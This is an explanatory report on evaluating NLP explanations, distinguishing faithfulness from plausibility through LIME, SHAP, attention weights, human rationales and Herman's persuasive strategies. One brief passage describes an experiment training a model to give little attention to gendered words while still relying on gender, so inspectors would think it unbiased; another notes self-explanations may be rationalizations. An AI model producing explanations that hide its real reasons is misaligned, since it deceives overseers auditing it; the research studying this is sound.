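# Separating faithfulness from plausibility in the evaluation of NLP explanations

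## What it means to explain a text model's decision

In natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, an explanation of a model's decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular text. Demand for explanations grew in the second half of the 2010s, as neural networks replaced older systems that people could more or less read. An explanation can convince its reader without being accurate about what went on in the model, and the reverse is also possible. For some years, NLP researchers often took the fact that an explanation looked right to people as evidence that it was accurate.

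### From words to a label

Much of this research deals with text classifiers. A text classifier takes a text, computes a probability for each label on a fixed list, and outputs the most probable label. The labels might be "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "spam" and "not spam" for an email. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a small example by hand in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook.

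Their classifier reduces a film review to six numbers. They include the count of positive words such as "great" (three in this review), the count of negative words (two) and the logarithm of the review's length (4.19). Each number has a weight, which a classifier normally learns from labelled examples. The weights here include 2.5 for positive words, −5.0 for negative words and 0.7 for length. The classifier multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products and a constant to get a score, z = 0.833. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Because this is above 0.5, the classifier labels the review "positive".

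The arithmetic explains this decision without any special method. Positive words added 7.5 to the score, negative words subtracted 10, and length added about 2.9. Without the length term, the score would have been −2.1 and the label "negative". Someone reading the review, which praises the cast and the music, would probably not have guessed that its length changed the label.

The classifiers that researchers wanted to explain around 2018 were far larger. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network that became a common basis for text classifiers. The network's smaller version has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, including weights), and its larger version has 340 million. In a familiar last step, an output layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights and converts the results into label probabilities. In the smaller version, this list has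 768 numbers, which summarise the whole text after twelve layers of computation have mixed the words' representations, and are not counts of anything.

Neural networks are hard to explain even though a developer can print out every parameter. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, compare them with earlier systems, whose inputs were often features a linguist could name, such as word classes or syntactic categories. In principle, one could look up how much weight the system gave to each feature. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, make a similar comparison with decision trees. A person can read the rule at each node of a decision tree, but it is much less clear what a node or layer of a neural network represents or how it contributes to the prediction.

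### The forms an explanation takes

The most common explanation in this period was a set of importance scores, usually one per input word, for how much each word mattered to the decision. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 50 papers from the main NLP conferences and found that 29 relied on such scores. Colouring the text by score produces a heat-map. One method of scoring measures how sharply the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. Another uses attention weights, numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each word's representation contributes to the next step. The model already computes these weights to make its prediction, so they need no extra calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, disputed that they show which words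 mattered, though they are easy to read that way.

Eight of the 50 papers used a surrogate, a second and usually simpler model that imitates the first. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Take the sentence "A superb cast, directed by Spielberg". LIME makes many copies of it with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probabilities. It then fits a linear model with one weight per word, up to a fixed number of words, choosing the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

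Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's estimate of it, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original sentence. The fitted weights serve as importance scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to be "locally faithful", meaning that the linear model should behave like the classifier on texts close to the one being explained, even if it behaves differently on other texts. Danilevsky and colleagues warn that any surrogate may arrive at its outputs by a completely different mechanism from the original model's.

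One of LIME's first demonstrations shows its practical appeal. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction pointed to a problem that the accuracy figure didn't reveal. It gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

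Importance scores cover all or many of the words in the input. A highlight, also called an extractive rationale, is a simpler form of explanation that presents a selection of the input words as the explanation of the decision. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will not "waste any more words on it". A highlight for the label "negative" might cover only the first phrase, or both.

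Some decisions depend on knowledge that appears nowhere in the input, and no highlight can supply it. In another of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, one sentence describes a race dog running on the track, a second has a race dog running around his yard, and the label is "contradiction". The explanation reads: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This is a free-text explanation, one written in ordinary sentences. (Wiegreffe and Marasović also describe structured explanations, such as chains of facts, which fall somewhere between free text and a fixed form.)

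Free text is the easiest form of explanation to read, but it warrants some suspicion when a separate component writes it after the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces one for each decision of a classifier. The generator learns to write what a person would write, and nothing in its training ties its sentences to what the classifier did. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) observes, researchers call these methods "rationalization", and a rationalization in the dictionary sense can be false.

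That generator, like LIME, gives post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an existing model after the decision. A built-in explanation comes from the same computation as the prediction. The simple film-review classifier has one, and so does a model that first picks out some words and then decides from those words alone. Danilevsky and colleagues counted built-in explanations in 36 of the 50 papers and post-hoc ones in 14, but these numbers depend on treating attention weights as built in. A built-in explanation is not necessarily accurate, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard inherent interpretability as a claim that researchers have to verify like any other.

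### What people would have marked

Another kind of highlight, the human rationale, consists of the words that annotators marked as justifying a label, so it describes people rather than models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators mark the phrases in film reviews that justified the label. For a positive review, these were the words that "would tell someone to see the movie", such as "the romance was enchanting".

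Zaidan and colleagues collected rationales to train classifiers from fewer examples, not to evaluate explanations. With the largest training set, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. They also measured agreement among four annotators. For each annotator, between 76% and 91% of the marked phrases overlapped with a phrase marked by at least one of the others, but between individual pairs the overlap was as low as 40%. On a few reviews, one annotator marked a phrase as grounds for "positive" and another marked part of the same phrase as grounds for "negative".

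Researchers later began to evaluate explanations by comparing them with human rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven datasets with human rationales so that researchers could compare the words people chose with the words highlighted as the model's reasons. A close match shows that the highlighted words look sensible, but, as DeYoung and colleagues point out, it does not establish that the model relied on them.

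### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. This report uses both terms in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the gap between faithfulness and plausibility with two extremes. A complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince no one. If researchers instead asked people which words they would have relied on, then showed them their own answers as the model's reasons, those people would find the explanation entirely convincing even though it had nothing to do with the model.

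Real cases are less extreme and harder to spot. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. "Masterpiece" and "enjoyable" counted strongly towards "positive", but so did "spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews, so his name was a useful clue, although it expresses no opinion. The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight towards "negative" than the word "failure". Shortcuts like these often don't lower accuracy in an ordinary test, because the test reviews contain the same pattern, but they can mislead the classifier when a Spielberg film is bad. Neural networks can have the same problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*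 (2023) found "Spielberg" among the genuinely positive words in the representations of RoBERTa, a neural network.

A classifier could score the earlier example, "A superb cast, directed by Spielberg", with a weight of 2 on "Spielberg" and 0 on every other word. The total score would be 2, which gives the sentence a probability of 0.88 of being positive. Deleting "superb" leaves the probability at 0.88, but replacing "Spielberg" with an unknown director's name lowers it to 0.50. A highlight on "superb" is a plausible explanation of this decision, since most people would call the sentence positive because of that word, but it is unfaithful. A highlight on "Spielberg" is implausible but faithful, because only that word affects the score.

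A second classifier illustrates the other two combinations. It puts the weight of 2 on "superb" and 0 elsewhere, and gives the sentence the same probability, 0.88.

| The model relies on | The highlight is on | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | "superb" | no | yes |
| "Spielberg" | "Spielberg" | yes | no |
| "superb" | "superb" | yes | yes |
| "superb" | "Spielberg" | no | no |

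Swapping one classifier for the other reverses every answer on faithfulness without changing any answer on plausibility. Plausibility depends on the highlight and the reader, so a reader's approval does not show which classifier produced the label. Plausibility can also vary between readers, and a developer who has seen many such shortcuts might find "Spielberg" quite believable.

If an explanation highlights "Spielberg", a reader may suspect that the model used a bad clue or that the explanation is wrong. Lyu and colleagues note that an implausible explanation is compatible with either. A highlight on "superb" gives the reader no reason for suspicion, so it is more dangerous when the model actually relied on the director's name.

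Researchers can measure both faithfulness and plausibility for the same explanation. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did so in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, using a model that predicted how one person or thing in a sentence felt about or affected another. To assess the faithfulness of its attention weights, they masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words they had to check, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching that word. To assess plausibility, they made the same count for a word that human annotators had marked. Where the human rationales were too long for this, they asked crowd workers which of two attention displays explained the sentiment better.

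Which property matters depends on how the explanation will be used. A developer looking for faults needs faithfulness and can accept explanations that look strange, since these are often the useful ones, as with "Posting" and "Host". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge will believe the explanation and the consequences are legal. A patient has to understand an explanation before it is useful, so plausibility matters more than it does for the developer. But if a model diagnoses flu and the explanation cites sneezing and a headache, neither of which affected the prediction, the patient may accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons sounded right.

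## Deciding which property an explanation is meant to have

A developer may claim that a highlight shows which words a classifier used, which requires evidence from the classifier, or that people find the highlight convincing, which requires evidence from people. An evaluation can't sensibly begin until someone has said which claim is being made. For years, many papers claimed only that a method was "interpretable", which could mean either. By about 2020, NLP researchers were calling the first property faithfulness and the second plausibility. Other parts of AI research had already drawn similar distinctions under other names.

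### Explanations and justifications

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, credits Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) as one of the first systems to separate explaining a recommendation from justifying it. A justification gives the user reasons to accept the result. It may present the background knowledge that went into the decision, but it may also be an attempt to persuade the user. The review's example of such an attempt is a system that tells users the country's best physicians supplied its input.

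*Attentive Explanations* (2016) made a similar distinction for systems that answer questions about images. An introspective explanation shows the mechanism behind the model's decision, while a justification presents evidence for the decision in a form people can understand. The paper recommends evaluating justifications by comparing them with ones people have written. This is reasonable for justifications, but it would make little sense for introspective explanations, because the people writing the reference explanations don't know the model's mechanism.

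In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, meant different things by it, and often claimed that models were interpretable without further argument. Lipton asked them to give a specific definition whenever they made this claim. Those who offer post-hoc explanations, he added, should state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanations achieve it.

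Lipton had already contrasted "faithfully" with "plausible" when discussing a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model puts the first one's internal state into words. The second model is trained on human players' explanations of their own strategy, so, like Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, it may give a person's reasons rather than the reasons behind the first model's action.

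The same doubt applies to language models that explain their own answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the model computes the explanation in a further pass, after it has given the answer. That pass could draw on whatever caused the decision, or it could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone. The text doesn't show which happened, because a computation can use a cause that the explanation omits.

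### Herman's descriptive and persuasive strategies

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, responded to this kind of worry with two definitions. Most of the explanations in question are simple models that approximate a complicated one, as LIME's linear model does. Herman calls the kind of simple model the "explanation vehicle", which might be a decision tree or, more narrowly, a decision tree of depth less than 10. An "explanation strategy" is the vehicle together with everything else needed to produce the explanation, including the quantity the method is designed to minimise.

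A descriptive strategy produces the explanation that matches the underlying model as closely as the form of explanation allows. Researchers might measure the match by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the explanation's outputs and the model's. A persuasive strategy accepts a looser match and often takes account of what the user knows, prefers or expects. Herman compares it to a persuasive argument, which balances accuracy against being convincing. In the most common case, which looks harmless, researchers keep the explanation short so that people can follow it.

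Herman allows for persuasive strategies, since users need to understand what they are shown, but is concerned that researchers may gradually adopt them without noticing. Many explanation methods optimise for low complexity and a close match to the model, but researchers then evaluate them by how well people understand, trust or use the results. People tend to understand and trust a model better when it fits their expectations. An explanation that agrees with a user's mistaken idea of the model can therefore score higher than one that corrects it.

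Publication then amplifies the effect. Methods with the best scores get published and other researchers build on them, so later methods keep whatever made the earlier ones score well. Suppose a classifier relied on the director's name, and one method tends to highlight "Spielberg" while another tends to highlight "superb". If users prefer "superb", the method that highlights it gets published and copied. After a few rounds, the surviving methods are good at finding words that people like, although nobody meant to mislead anyone. Herman calls the shared human tendencies behind this "implicit human cognitive bias".

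*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) repeats Herman's argument as a warning that human evaluation favours simpler descriptions and can lead to persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Herman's original argument was broader. Herman expected evaluations to reward agreement with the user's faulty understanding even when this made the explanation more complex, so controlling for length would not remove the bias.

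Herman's position paper reports no experiments. It cites earlier findings that people trust models which match their expectations, but it has no data showing that published methods have drifted in the way it describes. Its argument that the bias is a serious problem also depends on users' expectations predicting their trust or comprehension. Herman thought the bias would matter less in a field such as machine translation, where success means matching human performance.

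### Two ways to keep the trade-off visible

Both of Herman's remedies aim to let researchers choose how much accuracy to give up for the user's sake. One produces the explanation in two steps. A researcher first fits a decision tree that imitates the classifier as closely as possible, regardless of readability. The tree might have a depth of 40, so a text can pass through up to 40 questions before it gets a label. The researcher then removes every node below depth 10.

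Suppose, for illustration, that the full tree gives the same label as the classifier on 960 of 1,000 texts, and the shortened tree does so on 870. The shortened tree gives the reader at most ten questions to follow for any one decision, but it matches the classifier on 90 fewer texts. Both figures can be measured without human judges. User studies can then focus on how to shorten the tree for different readers, separately from the choice of a tree as the form of explanation. Only asking users to rate trees of depth 10 would not have revealed the loss of agreement.

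Herman's definitions are slightly awkward here because they also allow a depth limit to be part of the vehicle. The best tree of depth less than 10 would then count as descriptive, even if the limit was there for the reader's benefit. Anyone who calls an explanation descriptive in Herman's sense should therefore say what limits they had already imposed.

The other remedy is to write the user's expectations into the quantity that the method minimises. Herman's example is this term:

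C_user · Σ (y_user(x_i) − y_expl(x_i))²

Here y_user(x_i) is the output that the user expects for input x_i, and y_expl(x_i) is the output that the explanation predicts. C_user, or "user conviction", is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation's. Herman doesn't write out the rest of the objective. A natural choice is the squared difference between the classifier and the explanation, which gives:

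Σ (y_model(x_i) − y_expl(x_i))² + C_user · Σ (y_user(x_i) − y_expl(x_i))²

Suppose a review complains about the plot but mentions Spielberg. The classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the user expects 0.3. Explanation A puts a large weight on "Spielberg" and predicts 0.9. Explanation B gives the name less weight and predicts 0.5. A's prediction has a squared difference of 0 from the classifier's and 0.36 from the user's. For B, the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.04.

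| C_user | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 | tie |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | B |

The less accurate explanation ranks higher once C_user exceeds 0.5. If the explanation could predict any value, the best prediction would be (0.9 + 0.3 · C_user)/(1 + C_user). This equals 0.9 when C_user is 0, 0.7 when it is 0.5 and 0.6 when it is 1. The developer can see how far the user's expectation has moved the explanation from the classifier, and can set C_user to 0 to recover the descriptive version.

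Herman lists several drawbacks. Any human tendency that the researchers leave out of the formula will still bias the results unnoticed. Finding out what users know and expect takes considerable resources, and an objective with several competing terms is harder to optimise. The example term also compares predictions but ignores the reasons behind them. An explanation that predicted 0.3 for absurd reasons would match the user perfectly, although Herman suggests extending user conviction to individual features.

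### Whether attention explains depends on the claim

A disagreement about attention weights in 2019 made it hard for researchers to avoid naming the property they meant. Jain and Wallace asked whether the weights show why a model made its prediction, which they noted is sometimes called "faithful" explanation. They found that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction, and concluded that attention does not explain it. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded with their own experiments and also objected that the conclusion depends on what "explanation" means.

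Wiegreffe and Pinter started from Lipton's distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation. In one of Lipton's senses, a model is transparent if its individual parts correspond to something a person can understand. Attention weights arguably provide some of this, since they are a readable weighting of the network's internal representations. Wiegreffe and Pinter then turned to Riedl and Rudin for a looser notion, in which an explanation is a plausible reconstruction of a decision and need not be faithful.

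Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, wanted AI systems to give non-expert users "rationales" like those people give for their own actions. People can't report what their neurons did, so they invent a story consistent with what they know about themselves, and listeners accept it without taking it for an exact record. An accurate account, such as that a robot took an action because many trials had shown it was most likely to maximise future reward, could be useless to a non-expert. Riedl left open how incorrect rationales would affect people's trust.

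Rudin is a less comfortable source for the looser notion. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, does say that explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one would make the original model unnecessary. But this was a criticism. Rudin wanted people to stop using the word "explanation" for such approximations and call them something like "summaries of predictions". (Wiegreffe and Pinter cite an earlier version of the paper.)

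Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. On this view, ProPublica mistook a pattern in the scores for the way COMPAS calculates them.

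The definition of explanation changes how much Jain and Wallace's result matters. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternative attention weights are no objection, because two different accounts can both be convincing. The relevant evidence would be human judgements, which Jain and Wallace did not collect. If the claim is that certain words were responsible for the prediction, the alternative weights are a problem, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the test is sensible for that claim. They concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants plausible explanations, faithful ones, or both.

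This seems right, but the choice of definition still limits what an author can claim. An author who defends attention weights only as plausible explanations can't then use them as evidence of what the model did.

### The 2020 definitions

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg adopted the terms plausibility and faithfulness, citing Herman as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter. They tied plausibility to convincing people and faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning. They complained that many authors still conflated the two, and that most never named the property they were evaluating, even when it was clear from the work. As one of five guidelines for evaluation, they asked authors to name the property explicitly.

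They also gave "persuasiveness" as another name for plausibility, citing Herman. The two ideas are close but not the same. Herman's persuasive strategies are by definition less accurate than the best available strategy, so no strategy can be both persuasive and descriptive. But an explanation can be both plausible and faithful, such as a highlight on "superb" when the classifier relies on that word. Under Herman's definitions, the method that produced this highlight would not be persuasive, because it has given up no accuracy. A persuasive strategy might also fail, producing explanations that are inaccurate and convince nobody.

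Zhong and colleagues had already measured a case in which plausibility and faithfulness improved together. They trained a model's attention weights to match human rationales, using sentences in which one person or thing helps or harms another. The average number of words to check before reaching one that annotators had marked fell from 8 to 1.55. Where the model's prediction was correct, the number needed to reach the word that most influenced the model also fell, from about 8.5 to 2.

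On a second dataset, about people's attitudes, the same training improved only plausibility. Crowd workers preferred the trained weights in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0%, and judged the rest a draw. When words were ranked by the trained weights, it took about 17 words to reach the most influential one, more than with a random ordering. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the longer human rationales in this dataset caused this, because they included words that the model didn't need.

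Someone who wants to claim both properties therefore has to produce evidence for each.

### Rival terms

Jacovi and Goldberg's footnote on terminology lists about a dozen expressions. For faithfulness and related properties, they found "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy", "accountability", "trustworthy", "transparency" and "robustness", and they noted that authors often write "explainability" and take faithfulness to be included. They trace "faithful interpretability" to Harrington, Morley and colleagues (1985), in *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a book on mathematical logic.

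Some of these words are only rough synonyms. The footnote gives "descriptive" as another word for faithful, but one of the works it cites, *Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models* by Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues, uses both words in its title. "Fidelity" is more likely to cause confusion because it often means how well a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs, and the COMPAS case shows why that isn't enough to show faithfulness. Herman's descriptive strategies have the same problem when researchers compare outputs to measure how well an explanation matches the model.

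Other researchers drew different distinctions. Gilpin and colleagues contrasted interpretability with completeness, which they defined as describing a system accurately and in a way that lets people anticipate its behaviour in more situations. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports an earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness meant telling the whole truth and soundness meant telling nothing but the truth. A highlight that correctly shows only one of three influential words would be sound in Kulesza's sense but incomplete.

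Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three properties of explanations: generalizability, fidelity and "persuasibility". They defined persuasibility as usefulness to people, and said that it measures subjective satisfaction or comprehensibility. These need separate questions in a user study, because a reader can understand an explanation and still find it useless or unconvincing.

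| Term | Nearest property | What an author may mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | faithfulness | The surrogate's outputs match the model's, whatever information it uses |
| Descriptive | faithfulness | In Herman, the closest match to the model that the vehicle allows |
| Transparency | faithfulness | In Lipton, a person's understanding of how the model itself works |
| Completeness | faithfulness | In Gilpin and colleagues, accuracy that helps people anticipate behaviour |
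| Robustness | faithfulness | Small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same |
| Persuasiveness | plausibility | In Herman, giving up some accuracy, often to suit the user |
| Persuasibility | plausibility | In Yang and colleagues, usefulness, satisfaction or ease of understanding |

The 2020 definitions caught on but did not end the confusion. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses them as Jacovi and Goldberg wrote them. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) cites the same source but calls an explanation plausible if a human expert can interpret it. Its example of a faithful but implausible explanation is an accurate one made up of long lists of numbers that no human could read.

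A highlight that covers only the word "Spielberg" would be plausible in the medical paper's sense, because any reader can understand it, but implausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's, because few readers would be convinced by it. When a paper reports that its explanations are plausible, it is worth checking whether its evaluators were asked if they understood the explanations or if they were convinced by them.

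## Keeping human approval out of a faithfulness test

An evaluator who has specified which property they are testing still needs evidence relevant to that property. Jacovi and Goldberg claimed that researchers confused plausibility with faithfulness, and cited three works that conflated the two and four that didn't specify which one they were evaluating. Both lists are in footnotes that don't explain what each work did wrong, so the claim is hard to judge without reading the works.

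### What the named evaluations asked people to do

The charge fits one of the three well. *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2018) described a system that answers questions about images, explains each answer in a sentence, and links some of the words to regions of the image. Wu and Mooney objected that an earlier system, whose text generator had learned from human explanations, produced explanations that did not reflect its actual processing. Their own generator also learned from human explanations, but they steered it towards the objects that had received high attention weights when the system chose its answer.

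Crowd workers then ranked explanations for 1,000 correctly answered questions. They ranked the new system's sentence equal to or above a human-written one 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the earlier system. Workers also rated how well the highlighted regions "support the answer to the question". Over 75% of the ratings were positive, and Wu and Mooney took this as a sign that the explanations were well connected to the question-answering process. But the workers had not seen that process. If the answer is "bathroom" and the explanation highlights a toilet, most people will call the region supportive, even if the network relied on the tiles.

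Wu and Mooney also had a section on faithfulness, which the footnote doesn't mention. They found that, of the nouns that might refer to a visible object, the system had linked 81.7% to a segment of the image. This at least measures the system rather than its audience, but it is weak evidence because it doesn't show that the answer would have changed without those segments.

The case against *Evaluating neural explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) is weaker. Poerner and colleagues wrote that a good explanation method should reflect what the model attends to, not what humans attend to. Their example was the surname "Kolstad", which occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method marked the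 name as relevant, but the human annotator did not.

Their two main tests used no human judgments. In the first, they joined ten sentences from different documents and had a network classify the result. An explanation method earned a point if its top-scoring word came from a document with the label the network chose. A method could earn a point for picking "Kolstad" if the word came from an electronics post. In the second, a network predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural, and the method earned a point if it gave its top score to the grammatical subject.

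Both tests assume that the network's evidence is where a person would expect it to be. Poerner and colleagues admitted that this assumption can fail. In "few if any events in history", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb will be plural, but a method earns no point for choosing it. They argued that such exceptions do not invalidate comparisons between methods. That requires the exceptions to affect all methods about equally, which is doubtful, because a method that correctly reported the network's use of "few" would score lower here than one that always chose the subject.

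Later researchers have classified these tests in different ways. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues list the work among studies that take human reasoning as the ground truth. Lyu and colleagues put the mixed-document test among those whose correct answer is known from how researchers built the data. "Conflation" seems too harsh a word for what Poerner and colleagues did, because they drew the distinction clearly before relying on an assumption that partly undid it.

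*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method for computing importance scores. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. To compare SHAP with other methods, Lundberg and Lee gave crowd workers very simple models and asked them to divide the credit for the output. In one model, presented as a story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer.

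The Shapley value averages what each man adds over every order in which the men could join. If the best scorer joins before the runner-up, he adds $5 and the runner-up adds nothing. If he joins after the runner-up, he adds $1 and the runner-up adds $4. The averages are $3 for the best scorer, $2 for the runner-up and $0 for the third man. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the other methods.

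These workers knew the model completely, so they weren't guessing at how it worked. But other ways to divide the credit are equally true to the rule. For example, crediting each person with what the group would lose without them gives the best scorer $1 and the other two nothing. The workers' answers show which division people find natural, but they don't show that SHAP will find the right words in a neural network. Lundberg and Lee fairly described the result as "consistency with human intuition", but they also used it to support their claim that SHAP gives better explanations.

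A follow-up, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), was more explicit. It asked 33 people to explain four small models that combined fever, cough and headache into a sickness score. If a method's explanations matched theirs, the paper called the method consistent with human intuition.

The works on Jacovi and Goldberg's other list have a milder fault. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, collected people's annotations of texts and images so that others could score explanations against them. They offered this as a way to evaluate the "quality or human interpretability" of explanations, which leaves unclear whether a high score means that an explanation is accurate. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) compared SHAP's scores with human intuition and separately tested whether the scores helped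 people with their task. The scores agreed with intuition in most cases, but showing them had no detectable effect on task performance. Neither result provides much evidence about whether SHAP described the model accurately.

An evaluation that confuses plausibility with faithfulness can mislead people who later rely on the explanation method, such as the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the explanation cites previous convictions when the model relied on the defendant's address. If researchers had validated the method by asking lawyers whether its explanations looked right, this one would have passed easily, and the judge would have a published evaluation as a further reason to believe it.

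Models can also be built to produce misleading explanations. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to give very little attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender for its predictions. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would have thought the model was unbiased.

### The guidelines and the reasons for them

In the first of their five guidelines, Jacovi and Goldberg ask evaluators to name the property they are evaluating and to use a method suited to it. They also ask designers of explanation methods to say which property they prioritize.

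They also exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality, arguing that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, people can't supply a set of correct explanations to train or test against. Human judges can, however, report on an explanation's plausibility.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) later tested whether people can tell what influenced a model. They used two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They picked a sentence from the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which one had influenced the chosen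 sentence, giving them the rewritten version as a hint.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. No participant got more than 48% of the 50 questions right. Even on the half of the questions where at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

In one question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the chosen sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier one that mentioned the distance. The method may partly explain this, since the original problem also gave the distance and the model could still read it there after the earlier sentence was deleted. Readers' accuracy also varied with the model, from 21% for Qwen-3 to 38% for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, readers can find a text easy to follow and still be wrong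 about which sentences influenced others, and asking more readers would not reliably correct the mistake.

A less obvious guideline is to avoid gold labels, the answers people have recorded as correct. An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and gold labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. Suppose a classifier labels "A dull plot, even for Spielberg" as positive because of the director's name. The gold label is "negative", and the human rationale for it is "a dull plot". A highlight on "Spielberg" is faithful, but it gets the lowest possible score for overlap with the rationale, even though it reveals the kind of error a developer would want to find.

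Some evaluations avoid this problem by leaving out the mistakes. Poerner and colleagues also used Mohseni and Ragan's human-marked documents for comparison, and discarded the 20% to 27% that their networks had misclassified. They kept mistakes in the verb test, where a method could earn a point for choosing any noun that matched the network's prediction. For one combination of method and network, the success rate was 96% on correct predictions and 63% on wrong ones. The method may have explained the mistakes badly, or the mistakes may not have depended on any noun. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because the expected answer again comes from a person's idea of how the task works.

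In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) gave an extreme example using images. They used the pointing game, in which an explanation succeeds if its most important pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. Their model for recognising handwritten digits was linear, so its weights explained its scores exactly. They changed the weights so that the top left pixel contributed most to the score of every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but success in the pointing game fell from 100% to 0%.

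The corner pixel raised all ten scores by the same amount, so it never affected which digit the model chose. This makes the example a little less decisive, since someone who asked why the model chose 7 over 1 could reasonably want an explanation that left the pixel out. But the exact explanation of the model's scores still went from perfect to worthless on this measure, and only because the model had become strange.

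Because Jacovi and Goldberg doubt claims of inherent interpretability, another guideline is that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Claims of faithfulness can easily go untested, as with Wu and Mooney's system. They wrote that one of its internal representations "faithfully represents the focus" of the answering process because they had derived it from attention-weighted image features. That describes how they built the system, but whether those features determined the answer still needs to be tested.

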